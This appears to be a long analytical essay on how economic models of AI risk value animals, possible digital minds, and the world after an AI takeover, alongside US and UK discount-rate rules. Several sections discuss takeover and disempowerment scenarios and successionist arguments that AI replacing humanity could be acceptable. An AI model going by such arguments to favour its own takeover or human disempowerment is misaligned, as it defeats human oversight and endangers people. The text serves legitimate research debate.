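Policymakers rarely consider animal welfare, according to Rutgers' *Policymakers Should Consider Animal Welfare in Decisions*, which summarises a 2023 article in *Science* by Mark Budolfson and colleagues. When cost-benefit studies put a money value on farm animals' welfare, they usually base it on what that welfare is worth to humans, such as what shoppers would pay for eggs from uncaged hens. This leaves out how being caged affects the hens themselves.

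Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, reviewed 73 publications on counting animals for their own sake. Most of the studies that work through real cases need an estimate of how much welfare an animal can have compared with a human. Those estimates vary enormously even for one species:

| Evidence used | Chicken's capacity for welfare (human = 1) |
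|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 0.000003 to 0.017, depending on how welfare rises with neurons |
| Number of cortical neurons | 0.0035 or 0.0038 |
| A long list of mental and emotional capacities | 0.332, with a 90% range from 0.002 to 0.869 |

Suppose a larger cage improves a hen's year by a quarter of the value of the best year she could have, and a year of healthy human life is worth $500,000. The larger cage is then worth 38 cents a year at the lowest estimate, about $440 at 0.0035, and about $109,000 at the highest.

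Neuron counts are easy to obtain, but even researchers who use them admit that the method has serious flaws and treat it mainly as a demonstration. The list of capacities comes from the philosopher Bob Fischer, who checks which ones each species has. Critics reply that a solitary animal doesn't suffer from lacking romantic love, and that one could just as well mark humans down for having a weaker sense of smell than dogs. Fischer concedes that the method may measure the variety of an animal's feelings better than their intensity. Some philosophers think that all species have the same capacity for welfare, because pleasure and pain evolved under similar pressures. Dusel and Wieck consider the arguments for equal capacities as strong as those for different ones.

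The economists Kevin Kuruc and Jonathan McFadden instead assume, as Dusel and Wieck describe it, that a farm animal is as badly off as a person living on $1 a day. They use the international poverty line, then $1.90 a day, to turn welfare into money. Dusel and Wieck convert the result to a cost of about €4,100 per kilogram of chicken meat, while the same conversion gives €22 for another study. Kuruc and McFadden call their assumption rather arbitrary and offer it as a proof of principle. The assumption also implies that a person on $1 a day has a life worse than nothing, much as high values of γ do for people on low incomes.

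Some researchers fix the sign of w before they look at any animals. Kuruc and McFadden allow only negative values, so their method cannot find that a chicken has a good life. They chose this restriction partly because they find it reasonable to assume that farm animals generally have bad lives. They also have an ethical reason, which is that the total view would favour farming more chickens if a chicken's life were good on balance, and they want to avoid that conclusion. Another team rules out negative values, and therefore bad lives, on the ethical ground that death is generally not in an animal's interest.

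Whether the animals' welfare is positive or negative matters as much as how heavily it is weighted. If each of the 300 chickens had a welfare of +0.5 and a were 0.332, doubling their number would raise the break-even risk from 20% to 33%. With a welfare of −0.5 instead, the planner would refuse AI outright.

A modeller must also avoid counting the same difference twice. If w already reflects a chicken's smaller capacity for pleasure and pain, reducing a for the same reason discounts the chicken's welfare a second time. Reducing a as well would need a separate moral argument that equal suffering matters less in a chicken. The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts such a view. He finds it very counterintuitive to toss a coin to decide whether to save a drowning mouse or a drowning human, even if both have equally strong interests at stake.

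### AI systems as possible welfare subjects

The main dispute about AI systems is whether they have any welfare, while for chickens it is how much they have. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally by around 2035. They describe two routes, one through consciousness and one through robust agency, which involves planning and reasoning about what to do. Each route combines a moral premise, that the capacity is enough to make a being matter, with a factual premise, that certain kinds of computation produce it and will exist in AI systems soon. Long and colleagues take no position on how much such systems would matter or what would be good for them, so their argument rules out confidently assuming zero but doesn't supply a value for a or w.

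Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The group put the chance that someone will create one at 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100. Many of the experts study digital minds, and people who choose that subject may be more likely than others to think such minds are possible.

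A probability can enter the welfare function in the same place as a moral weight. Suppose successful AI means running 1,000 AI systems alongside the 100 people, and each system, if it has any welfare, has +0.1 or −0.1. Human welfare rises from 100 to 125 as before, and the systems stop running if humanity dies out. (If they kept running, extinction would no longer be worth zero.)

| Chance that the systems have welfare | Break-even risk if their lives are good | Break-even risk if their lives are bad |
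|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 23% | 17% |
| 20% | 31% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 43% | None |

The 20% row could describe someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the systems are conscious, or someone who is certain they are conscious but thinks their welfare counts for a fifth as much as a human's. Better evidence about consciousness should change the first person's answer but not the second's, so a modeller who reports only a weight of 0.2 doesn't show how much of it is a factual estimate and how much is a value judgement.

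Comparing welfare between humans and machines is harder than comparing it between humans and other animals. Neurons may be a guide to a chicken's experience because chickens and humans share much of their evolutionary history and have broadly similar nervous systems. Nobody knows how much processing in a silicon chip would correspond to a given amount of pain. An AI system, unlike a chicken, can answer questions about its experience, but those answers are currently poor evidence because language models learn to talk about feelings from text that humans wrote. The answers could become more useful if researchers learn to check them against what happens inside the system.

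Companies have taken some early steps. Long and colleagues report that in 2024 Google was recruiting a scientist to work on questions including machine consciousness. They also report that a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic argued, in a personal capacity, that the company should prepare for commitments on AI welfare. *Digital Minds in 2025: A Year in Review* adds that Anthropic planned to have some of its 2026 research fellows work on model welfare. This work could eventually narrow the range for w, but it doesn't settle the value of a.

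### Minds that gain more from resources than people do

The invented AI systems had less welfare per head than humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could have more. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Its designers could free it from boredom and pain. It might also need few resources to run. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one.

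Shulman and Bostrom also list fast copying among the paths to super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this confuses one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so only together. In the formula, the first case raises w and the second raises N. The distinction matters in population ethics because a planner with a person-affecting view has no reason to create a billion happy copies, but does have a reason to speed up a happy mind that already exists.

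Shulman and Bostrom, drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson and others, also describe a market in which companies keep copying digital minds until a mind's wage only just covers the cost of running it. That wage could be too low to keep a human alive. A basic income shared equally among all humans and digital minds could also be too low. A budget that pays 100 people $20,000 each would pay only $200 each if there were also 9,900 digital minds. Economic models that treat AI purely as capital leave out digital minds' claims to income.

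A planner who only added up welfare would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it may be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

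The 90% figure depends heavily on the curvature of utility. Suppose total wealth would allow each person a million times today's consumption. A human share of 0.01% would then give everyone 100 times today's level. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, this is 99.9% as good for a human as the full million at γ = 2. With log utility it is only 54% as good, and reaching 90% would take total wealth of roughly 10³⁷ times today's consumption per person. People who reject a ceiling on utility therefore have much more to lose from the compromise.

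### Do the reasons for exclusion support a zero?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom classes digital minds with moral status as an "arcane" consideration, along with aliens and theology. He calls these matters relevant and important, but says they are harder to deal with and would obscure simpler points. This is a fair reason to publish an analysis that covers only humans, but it doesn't support the claim that digital minds don't matter. Shulman and Bostrom had already warned that ignoring the interests of digital minds could be a moral catastrophe.

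The lack of an agreed measure supports a separate analysis, not a weight of zero. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe also differ enormously, and economists don't respond by setting it to zero. But estimates of the weight to give a chicken's welfare differ by a factor of almost 300,000, so a single figure combining humans and animals would mostly reflect which estimate the modeller picked. A modeller can instead report the weight at which the decision changes. In the chicken example this is 1/6, and readers can judge for themselves whether a chicken's welfare counts for more than that.

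Giving AI systems zero weight is risky too. Long and colleagues warn that people could do serious harm by ignoring AI systems that matter morally, or by sacrificing human or animal interests for systems that don't. The second mistake would be easy to exploit. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a digital mind a preference that is very easy to satisfy, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once. If every satisfied preference counted as welfare, a company could raise measured social welfare by running millions of such systems.

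A better argument for giving animals and digital minds zero weight is that their huge numbers could swamp every other concern. Even a low weight doesn't prevent this if the population is large enough. At a weight of 0.001, a trillion digital minds count for as much as a billion people. But a planner can also prevent swamping by capping the total influence of non-human welfare, guaranteeing humans a share of resources, or ruling out some actions whatever the sum. A cap has the drawback that any suffering beyond it counts for nothing, but a weight of zero excludes all non-human suffering from the start. The total view also lets future people swamp those now alive, and economists who adopt it don't respond by leaving future people out.

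The last argument is that governments have a mandate to serve humans. In a Swedish survey of 1,072 people that Dusel and Wieck cite, 49% said public decisions should count animal suffering equally with human suffering, 44% said it should count less and 3% said more. Only 4% thought it should count solely through human concern for animals or not at all. But respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and Dusel and Wieck note that shoppers pay less for animal welfare than their answers to researchers suggest. In an American survey, respondents on average equated one human's suffering with that of roughly 8,500 to 14,300 farm animals. At a weight that low, the chickens would hardly affect the break-even risk in the example. If AI brought billions of farm animals or digital minds for every person, even that weight would change the decision.

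## Is a world in which AI replaces humanity worth nothing?

The example with digital minds assumed that AI systems stop running if humanity dies out. An AI that had taken over would probably keep running, and it might build a civilisation of its own. Jones values that civilisation at zero, as do Growiec and Prettner, so their break-even risks are the same whether its members would be thriving, unconscious or in agony.

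### How the zero gets into the models

Jones defines zero as the utility of being dead. For a fixed group of people, this choice only sets the scale. For example, adding 50 to each of the earlier values (100 without AI, 125 with it and zero after extinction) leaves the break-even risk at 20%.

But the planner also assigns this zero to the whole world after humanity, and an economist can't learn from how people feel about their own deaths what that world would contain or be worth.

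Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the world after an existential catastrophe as worth about zero by definition. They define such a catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. These two criteria conflict if a flourishing AI civilisation replaces humanity, because every human is dead but global welfare may be high. Their planner gives up consumption to lower the risk of losing the whole value of the future. If the world after a catastrophe were worth half as much as that future, each reduction in risk would be worth half as much as it is in their model.

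Growiec and Prettner are more open about the choice, saying that they judge outcomes from a "human-centric" perspective. In their most direct route to extinction, a misaligned AI stops producing the goods that keep people alive and makes something else, such as paperclips. They give the AI the same utility function and discount rate as humanity and change only the good it values. If the planner counted both goods equally, a misaligned AI would be worth as much as an aligned one. The formula describes what the AI pursues and doesn't imply that it feels anything, so there may be excellent reasons not to count paperclips, but those reasons come from ethics and the study of consciousness, not from the economic model.

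Growiec and Prettner also require consumption to stay above subsistence, so flow utility is never negative. They mention people suffering in a dystopian world under AI rule, but their welfare function cannot rank such a world below extinction.

### A value for the world after a takeover

To replace the zero, let the future without AI be worth 1. Successful AI multiplies this by k, and a takeover leaves a world worth a share s of it. The planner adopts AI if

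(1 − δ)·k + δ·s > 1

Setting the two sides equal and solving for δ gives

δ* = (k − 1)/(k − s)

The table shows how the break-even risk changes with s. The first column of results uses the gain implied by Jones's scenario of 10% growth at γ = 2.

| Value of the world after a takeover, s | k = 1.05 | k = 1.25 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 8.3% |
| −1 | 2.5% | 11% | 33% |
| 0 | 4.9% | 20% | 50% |
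| 0.5 | 9.3% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At s = 1 the planner accepts any risk, because a takeover would leave the world no worse than it would have been without AI. A high s matters most when the benefits of AI are small. At γ = 2, Jones's planner is cautious because people are already rich and have little to gain, but this caution also depends on AI successors being worth much less than people.

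A negative s describes a world of suffering, and it matters as much as a positive one. The planner loses 1 − s in a takeover, so lowering s by 0.5 increases the loss by as much as raising s by 0.5 reduces it. There is no limit to how far s can fall, but once it reaches 1, raising it further does not change a now-or-never choice.

A planner who is unsure about s should use its average. Suppose k = 2 and a takeover has a 90% chance of leaving an empty world (s = 0) and a 10% chance of leaving one with s = −10. The average is −1, and the acceptable risk falls from 50% to 33%. Zero could also be the average of very good and very bad possibilities. That is a more defensible reason to set s = 0 than assuming that nothing of value could exist, but the modeller would have to explain the forecast behind it.

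An AI could cause suffering without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and an AI indifferent to suffering might build worker systems that feel pain if this were an efficient way to control them. People already treat farm animals similarly, which suggests that a future under human control could also contain a lot of suffering. A planner who counts such minds should include them in k as well as s.

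The share s could also be far above 1. The commenter on Ord's essay who raised the problem of AI takeover thinks that, within five years of a singularity, minds could have more than 10²⁰ years of experience per calendar year if AI captured most of the sun's energy, compared with about 8 billion for humanity today. On the total view, both k and s could be enormous, positive or negative. If k is enormous and a takeover would be exactly as bad as success would be good, the break-even risk is about 50%. If instead the AI civilisation had even a tiny fraction of the value of success, s would exceed 1, and the planner would accept any risk rather than give up AI for ever.

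Safety would still matter. Cutting the risk of a takeover by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 × (k − s), which is huge if k is huge and s is much smaller. Whether humans or AI systems inherit the future hardly matters only if s is close to k. The long delays that a planner with the total view would accept to make AI safer also depend on the gap between k and s.

### AI systems as heirs

Some people think s could be high because AI systems would be humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised this idea in *Mind Children* (1988), whose title refers to intelligent machines that inherit human culture instead of human genes. In *The future of AI* (2026), the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wants people to embrace it with pride.

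Sutton argued at greater length in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems or augmented humans will succeed us. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation can make humanity act as one, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said we can choose to see these successors as offspring and celebrate their achievements.

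Even if succession were certain, we could not infer s from that, and Sutton accepts that some of the possible outcomes are bad. Patel objected that kinship wouldn't be enough either, since Nazis were human and nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of them. People who want change still need to know what kind of change they will get. Sutton replied that people's attitude depends on how good they think the world is now, and called its present state "pretty bad".

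The formula supports Sutton on this point. Suppose success is worth 200 and a takeover 50. The break-even risk of takeover is 67% if the future without AI is worth 100, and 93% if it is worth 60, because someone pessimistic about humanity's prospects has less to lose. But Sutton also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which rules out a takeover that kills everyone, however admirable the successors.

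Sutton also argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* This could be a reason to give AI systems rights once they exist, or to avoid building systems that would deserve them, but it doesn't imply that it would be acceptable for them to replace people.

In a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI is morally valuable, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that some AI systems, though not all, might be good successors even if nobody had designed them to do what humans want. In one thought experiment, humans simulate Earth until evolution produces another civilisation, then let it take control of the real world. Christiano suggested first testing whether that civilisation would hand over control to others rather than risk extinction. The test applies the golden rule between civilisations,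 but passing it would be weak evidence of how the civilisation would treat everyone else.

Christiano disagrees with people who would be happy for AI descendants whatever those descendants chose to do. Such people compare AI systems to children, but he thinks it is just as accurate to compare them to corporations. On that comparison, an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe pursuing something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a forum post that quotes this passage, replies that even such a civilisation could be conscious and take satisfaction in reaching its goals. Wanting a luxury wristwatch is arguably no nobler than wanting a paperclip, but we still think it matters whether the person who wants the watch is happy.

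The post also argues that alignment may be roughly neutral on the total view, so that s is close to k. AI systems trained on human data would probably pick up many human concepts of value. Few humans are total utilitarians, and most would use their wealth for themselves and their families. Whether or not AI replaces humanity, conscious minds would mostly be a by-product of economic activity.

This argument underestimates what a few people could do. Suppose that 1% of resources went to people who deliberately created good lives, and that they produced 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as ordinary economic activity. They would create about ten times as much welfare as everyone else combined. The value of a world of AI systems therefore depends mainly on whether such altruists would be as common among them as among humans. Training on human data makes this possible, but doesn't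 make it likely. The case for a high s also assumes that AI systems can have welfare, which is uncertain.

Christiano's essay also gives a reason to prefer aligned AI even if unaligned successors might be good. People who keep control can still hand it over later. Suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 2, and a world run by successors is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. Handing over immediately is also worth 2 on average. But if people first find out which kind of successors they have, and hand over only to the good ones, the average is 3. This advantage is smaller if people could never find out, or if they would refuse to give up power even to successors who deserved it.

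### Why human survival might matter in itself

Other philosophers don't think welfare is all that matters when humanity ends. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagines a person who will live a normal lifespan but learns that everyone else will die shortly afterward. Scheffler argues that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem much less worthwhile to that person, even though their own life would be no shorter. What people value now depends on others living after them. This suggests that the prospect of extinction makes life worse before anyone dies, and flow utility from consumption doesn't include that harm. AI heirs might reduce the harm if people expected them to continue human projects and traditions, but probably not if people expected them to make paperclips forever.

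Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that people therefore have reason to preserve it. One can value a language or a species in this way without believing that the world is better the more speakers or animals it contains. A model could include this as an extra value h, which exists only while humanity survives. The break-even risk becomes

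δ* = (k − 1)/(k + h − s)

With k = 2 and an AI civilisation as good as the future without AI (s = 1), the planner would accept any risk if h were zero. If h equals the welfare of the future without AI (h = 1), the planner would accept a risk of at most 50%. Frick's view therefore gives a reason for caution even if the successors would flourish, but it doesn't imply that their welfare counts for nothing. The forum post on unaligned AI calls the view that the human species must continue "uncompelling", but acknowledges that delaying AI makes most sense on that view.

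A third position concerns what we owe to people already alive. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that causing extinction is wrong because of what it does to existing people, who may suffer, die early or lose much of what gives their lives meaning. In her view, the absence of later generations isn't enough to make it wrong, because not being born doesn't deprive anyone of a life. If everyone freely chose not to have children and was content to leave the world to machines, this objection would largely disappear, but Frick's would remain.

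Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or even good. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that such ideas spread partly because they relieve the discomfort of expecting AI to replace us. This gives people who work on AI good reason to be suspicious if they find successionism comforting, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

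### When people survive but lose control

A takeover might leave people alive, but Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as "doom" along with extinction and give both a value of zero. Suppose instead that half of takeovers would kill everyone and half would leave people with lives 80% as good as they would have had without AI. Then s is 0.4, and with k = 1.25 the break-even risk is 29% rather than 20%.

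Disempowered people could also be very rich. An AI that kept humans as dependants might let them consume more than they ever have, and a utility function that contains only consumption would count this as a success. A model can therefore treat the same world as a success or a total loss, depending on how the modeller labels it.

Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth requires AI to take over the important decisions, because human decision-making would be too slow, and that humanity can no longer interfere after that. Even in their best scenario, which they call cornucopia, people have therefore permanently lost control to an AI that happens to share their goals. Their objective counts only human consumption, so it gives this loss no weight. If the loss made the successful future 10% less valuable, k would fall from 1.25 to 1.125 and the break-even risk from 20% to 11%, assuming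 extinction is still worth zero.

### What could justify counting only humans?

The human-only standard is hard to defend as a claim about value. A modeller would need to show that AI successors can't have welfare, or that their welfare doesn't matter even if they can. Valuing human survival doesn't justify the standard, because a model can include that value without excluding anyone else's welfare. A person-affecting view that counts only those who exist today comes closest to justifying it. On that view, the world after a takeover that immediately kills everyone has zero value. But the view also excludes future humans, whom Jones's planner counts.

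The standard is more convincing as a limit on what a government may do. Citizens don't give their government power so that it can replace them with more deserving beings, and a government that killed them for this purpose would wrong them even if the world became better. But such a limit doesn't fit easily into an expected-value calculation. If a government may not sacrifice its citizens for AI successors, it isn't obvious that it may impose a 20% risk of death on them for faster growth.

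A duty to put citizens first also doesn't usually permit serious harm to outsiders. A government might therefore ignore the happiness of AI successors but still have to avoid creating a world full of suffering. Suppose k = 2 and a takeover is equally likely to lead to s = 1 or s = −1. If the government counts both outcomes in full, the average s is zero and the break-even risk is 50%. If it counts the good outcome as zero and the bad one in full, the average falls to −0.5 and the break-even risk to 40%.

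Setting s to zero can also be a simplification, which is reasonable if s is probably small. With k = 1.25, changing s from 0 to 0.1 raises the break-even risk only from 20% to 22%. A modeller who is less sure can solve for the value of s at which the decision changes. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, adopting AI is worthwhile in this example unless s is below −1.25. If the chance is 30%, adoption is worthwhile only if s is above 0.42, so anyone who favours it must assume the successors' world is worth more than 42% as much as the future humanity would have had without AI.

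## Do government cost-benefit rules settle these choices?

Governments publish values for many of these inputs because officials need them to decide whether a road, a hospital or a pollution limit is worth its cost. Economists who model AI catastrophe sometimes borrow them. Jones takes the figure of $10 million per life from US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Department of Transportation practice. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden uses discount rates of 2% to 4% and calls them roughly in line with the US and UK rates found through "a relatively quick google".

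Modellers choose which official figures to follow, even though these figures look neutral because the modellers didn't invent them. Jones follows US agencies on the value of a life, but sets the discount rate on welfare at 1%, curvature at 2 and the baseline weight on future generations at zero without appealing to any official rule.

### Circular A-4 in the United States

In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version uses two discount rates. OMB, as quoted by the think tank American Action Forum, describes 3% as the "social rate of time preference" and 7% as the average pre-tax return on private capital. OMB took the 3% from the return on government bonds, so it is not pure time preference despite its name, and both rates are descriptive.

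OMB revised the circular in November 2023, setting a default discount rate of 2% after proposing a single rate of 1.7% that April, as Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The lawyers Bergeson and Hutton describe the method as almost identical to the 2003 method, with newer numbers. The rate is therefore lower than in 2003 mainly because bond yields fell, not because OMB took a new view about future people.

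Other changes in 2023 involved ethical judgments. OMB explained when agencies can consider effects in other countries, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, and gave guidance on how costs and benefits fall on different groups. Agencies could choose to give more weight to people on low incomes, using a curvature of 1.4, so that a dollar to someone with half the median income counted for about 2.6 times as much as a dollar to someone at the median. With growth of 2%, this curvature and the 2% discount rate would imply pure time preference of −0.8%. OMB didn't present the two numbers as parts of one social welfare function, but a modeller who used both would have to explain why later generations should count for more than the present one.

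The 2023 version applied to new proposals from March 1, 2024, and to other final rules from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. On January 31, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. Economists have continued to argue for a revision. Joseph Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, made a qualified case for one in February 2026 (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

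Someone looking up the current US discount rate may find the new rates that OMB (2026) published in March under a different circular, A-94. Those rates are for cost-effectiveness studies and lease-or-buy decisions, and OMB states that they do not apply to regulation or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

### The Green Book in the United Kingdom

The Green Book is the UK Treasury's manual for judging public projects. HM Treasury explains that the manual's discount rate was based on private returns until 2003. Since then, the Treasury has built the rate from a version of the Ramsey rule. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) breaks down the 3.5% rate that applied until October 2026. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended a higher curvature, a lower growth rate and two new adjustments, but left the other parts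 unchanged.

| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Curvature times growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.9% |
| Adjustment for rare economic disasters | None | −0.5% |
| Adjustment towards bond yields, surveys and foreign practice | None | 0.1% |
| Allowance for catastrophe or risk | 1% | 1% |
| Total | 3.5% | 3% |

The government confirmed the cut to 3% in its October 2026 Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

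The allowance has stayed at 1%, but its justification may change. HM Treasury says it covers unpredictable risks, such as disruption from natural disasters, and includes a small premium for risks that affect the whole economy. Freeman and Groom point out that it mixes existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". If the entire 1% were a yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next century. Freeman and Groom would keep the 1% but justify it as compensation, because most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well.

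By contrast, pandemic preparedness and defences against large terrorist attacks are most useful when society is in trouble, so Freeman and Groom recommend discounting their benefits at only 1.5%. Some AI safety work could qualify for this rate, for instance if it prevented an attack that would leave survivors much poorer. The argument fits extinction less well because it relies on extra consumption being especially valuable to people who have become poor, and extinction would leave no survivors.

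Both the old and the recommended rates fall over time, because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow in the distant future. The table shows how much a loss of 1,000 that happens 100 years from now counts today.

| Rule | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003, return on private capital | 7% | 1 |
| US, 2003, time preference | 3% | 52 |
| US, 2023 | 2% | 138 |
| UK, before October 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | 51 |
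| The same, without pure time preference | 3%, falling to 2.14% | 77 |
| The same, for effects on health and life | 1.5%, falling to 1.071% | 276 |
| Recommended in 2026, most projects | 3%, falling to 2.25% | 78 |
| Recommended in 2026, pandemic preparedness and similar | 1.5%, falling to 0.75% | 339 |

The Treasury uses a lower rate for health, leaving out the part that comes from growth, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate. They would convert health into money, using an assumed value that could rise by about 2% a year, and discount it like everything else. With the old rates, this would give almost the same answer as a separate health rate.

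The row without pure time preference comes from a test that the Treasury required for projects lasting more than 50 years. The Treasury adopted Stern's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible when a policy makes large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Accepting a risk of extinction for the sake of growth seems to fit that description. But the Treasury used the test only as a check on the main result, and Freeman and Groom would abolish it. They want the Treasury to give its single best view of social welfare. Officials could still discuss fairness between generations separately, using a table of undiscounted costs and benefits.

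### Money rates in models of welfare

Both governments discount money, while the planner in an AI model discounts welfare. Houlden doesn't separate the two and discounts welfare at 2% to 4%. But 2 percentage points of the UK's 3.5% rate come from the growth term of the Ramsey rule. The model already includes that term through the curvature of utility, so discounting welfare at 3.5% counts it twice.

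The table shows the size of the error in the earlier example, where AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% and a year of life is worth six years of consumption. It lists the break-even risks that a modeller could derive from UK guidance.

| What the modeller takes from UK guidance | Discount rate on welfare | Curvature | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole 3.5% | 3.5% | 1 | 26% |
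| Pure time preference and the catastrophe allowance | 1.5% | 1 | 42% |
| The catastrophe allowance alone | 1% | 1 | 50% |
| Pure time preference alone | 0.5% | 1 | 62% |
| The same, with the curvature recommended in 2026 | 0.5% | 1.25 | 14% |
| The same, with the curvature used for income weights | 0.5% | 1.3 | 12% |

Only the first row is a mistake. The others depend on what the modeller thinks the catastrophe allowance means and which official curvature is appropriate. The UK government has used two values at once, 1 for comparing people at different dates and 1.3 for comparing rich and poor people today. HM Treasury's guidance cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for the first purpose before assuming 1. Raising the curvature from 1 to 1.25 changes the discount rate for a road by about half a percentage point. In this example, the same change lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 62%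 to 14%, because it puts a ceiling on utility.

### Official values for lives

US agencies generally use one average value of a statistical life for everyone affected by a rule, whatever their income. This keeps them from treating poorer people's deaths as less important. If an agency used a lower value for poor districts, it would tend to build safer roads in rich ones. But a single value can also make poorer people pay for more safety than they want. Suppose a rule costs each person $100 and lowers their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million per life, the benefit equals the cost. Someone whose own choices imply a value of $4 million would pay only $40 for the same protection, so the rule leaves them $60 worse off by their own standards.

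Income weights address part of this problem by counting costs to poorer people more heavily. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, a paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that many federal agencies could use such weights. The UK's Green Book already includes them, but Freeman and Groom found that officials apply them inconsistently.

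The rules also determine whose deaths count. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report any effects abroad separately. Suppose a policy lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it saves about 8.2 million people worldwide, including about 340,000 Americans. At $10 million per life, the worldwide benefit is $82 trillion and the American share is $3.4 trillion. Under the 2003 rules, the main estimate would include about 4% of the lives saved.

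Both governments count effects on future generations, at a discount, when those generations will exist anyway. But an agency that multiplies the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths avoided leaves out the people who would never be born because of extinction. They get zero weight, as in Jones's baseline.

In its January 2026 analysis of pollution limits for new gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including avoided deaths. It argued that its earlier estimates had given a false impression of precision. The agency didn't announce a lower value for a life, but the analysis still counts industry's costs in dollars, so avoided deaths affect the decision only if the decision-maker considers them separately. Modellers who cite EPA practice for a $10 million value of life are now citing an agency that applies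 that value to some deaths but not others.

### Rules for roads and hospitals

A discount rate is the rate at which a little consumption at one date can be exchanged for a little at another. It works well for almost all public projects, because they are too small to change the country's growth rate. But an AI that raised growth to 10% would also change the discount rate, from 3.5% to 11.5% under the old UK formula. An analyst who kept using 3.5% would be assuming that AI had no effect on growth.

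The Treasury has recognised a milder version of this problem. Its *Green Book Review 2025* found that the Green Book was ineffective at assessing transformational change, and promised the independent review of the discount rate. The IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* describes a working group of actuaries that also examined whether existing methods suit transformational projects.

Freeman and Groom conclude that government cost-benefit rules don't settle these choices. They recommend "explicit welfare analysis" instead of a standard discount rate for transformational projects, which may affect the economy's growth rate, and for effects more than 125 years away, where small errors in the discount rate have enormous consequences. Those later years matter a great deal in a decision about extinction because, with pure time preference of 0.5% and constant welfare, more than half of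 the value of the future lies beyond year 125.

Explicit welfare analysis means writing down a social welfare function and choosing its parameters, as Jones does and as Growiec and Prettner do. For a technology like AI, the UK's official advisers recommend making these choices openly, so an economist can't avoid them by following the advisers' guidance.

Freeman and Groom also advise against relying on discounting when a decision can't be reversed. They prefer a real options approach, which puts a value on keeping a choice open until more is known. For AI, this could favour delay even if the expected benefits of going ahead were positive, since society could still build the technology later but couldn't recover from extinction.

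In its much briefer 2003 advice on later generations, OMB acknowledges that comparing generations raises special ethical questions and lets agencies add a calculation at a lower discount rate, as long as the rate is above zero. At 1%, the loss of 1,000 in 100 years would count as 370. Agencies can still set pure time preference to zero under this rule, because growth alone can justify a positive rate on money.

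### Why defer to official figures?

The best reason to use official figures is that a government should make its many decisions consistently. If one agency spent up to $20 million to save a life and another refused to spend $2 million, moving money from the first to the second would save more lives at no extra cost. A common figure also makes it harder for officials to pick whatever number supports the project they favour.

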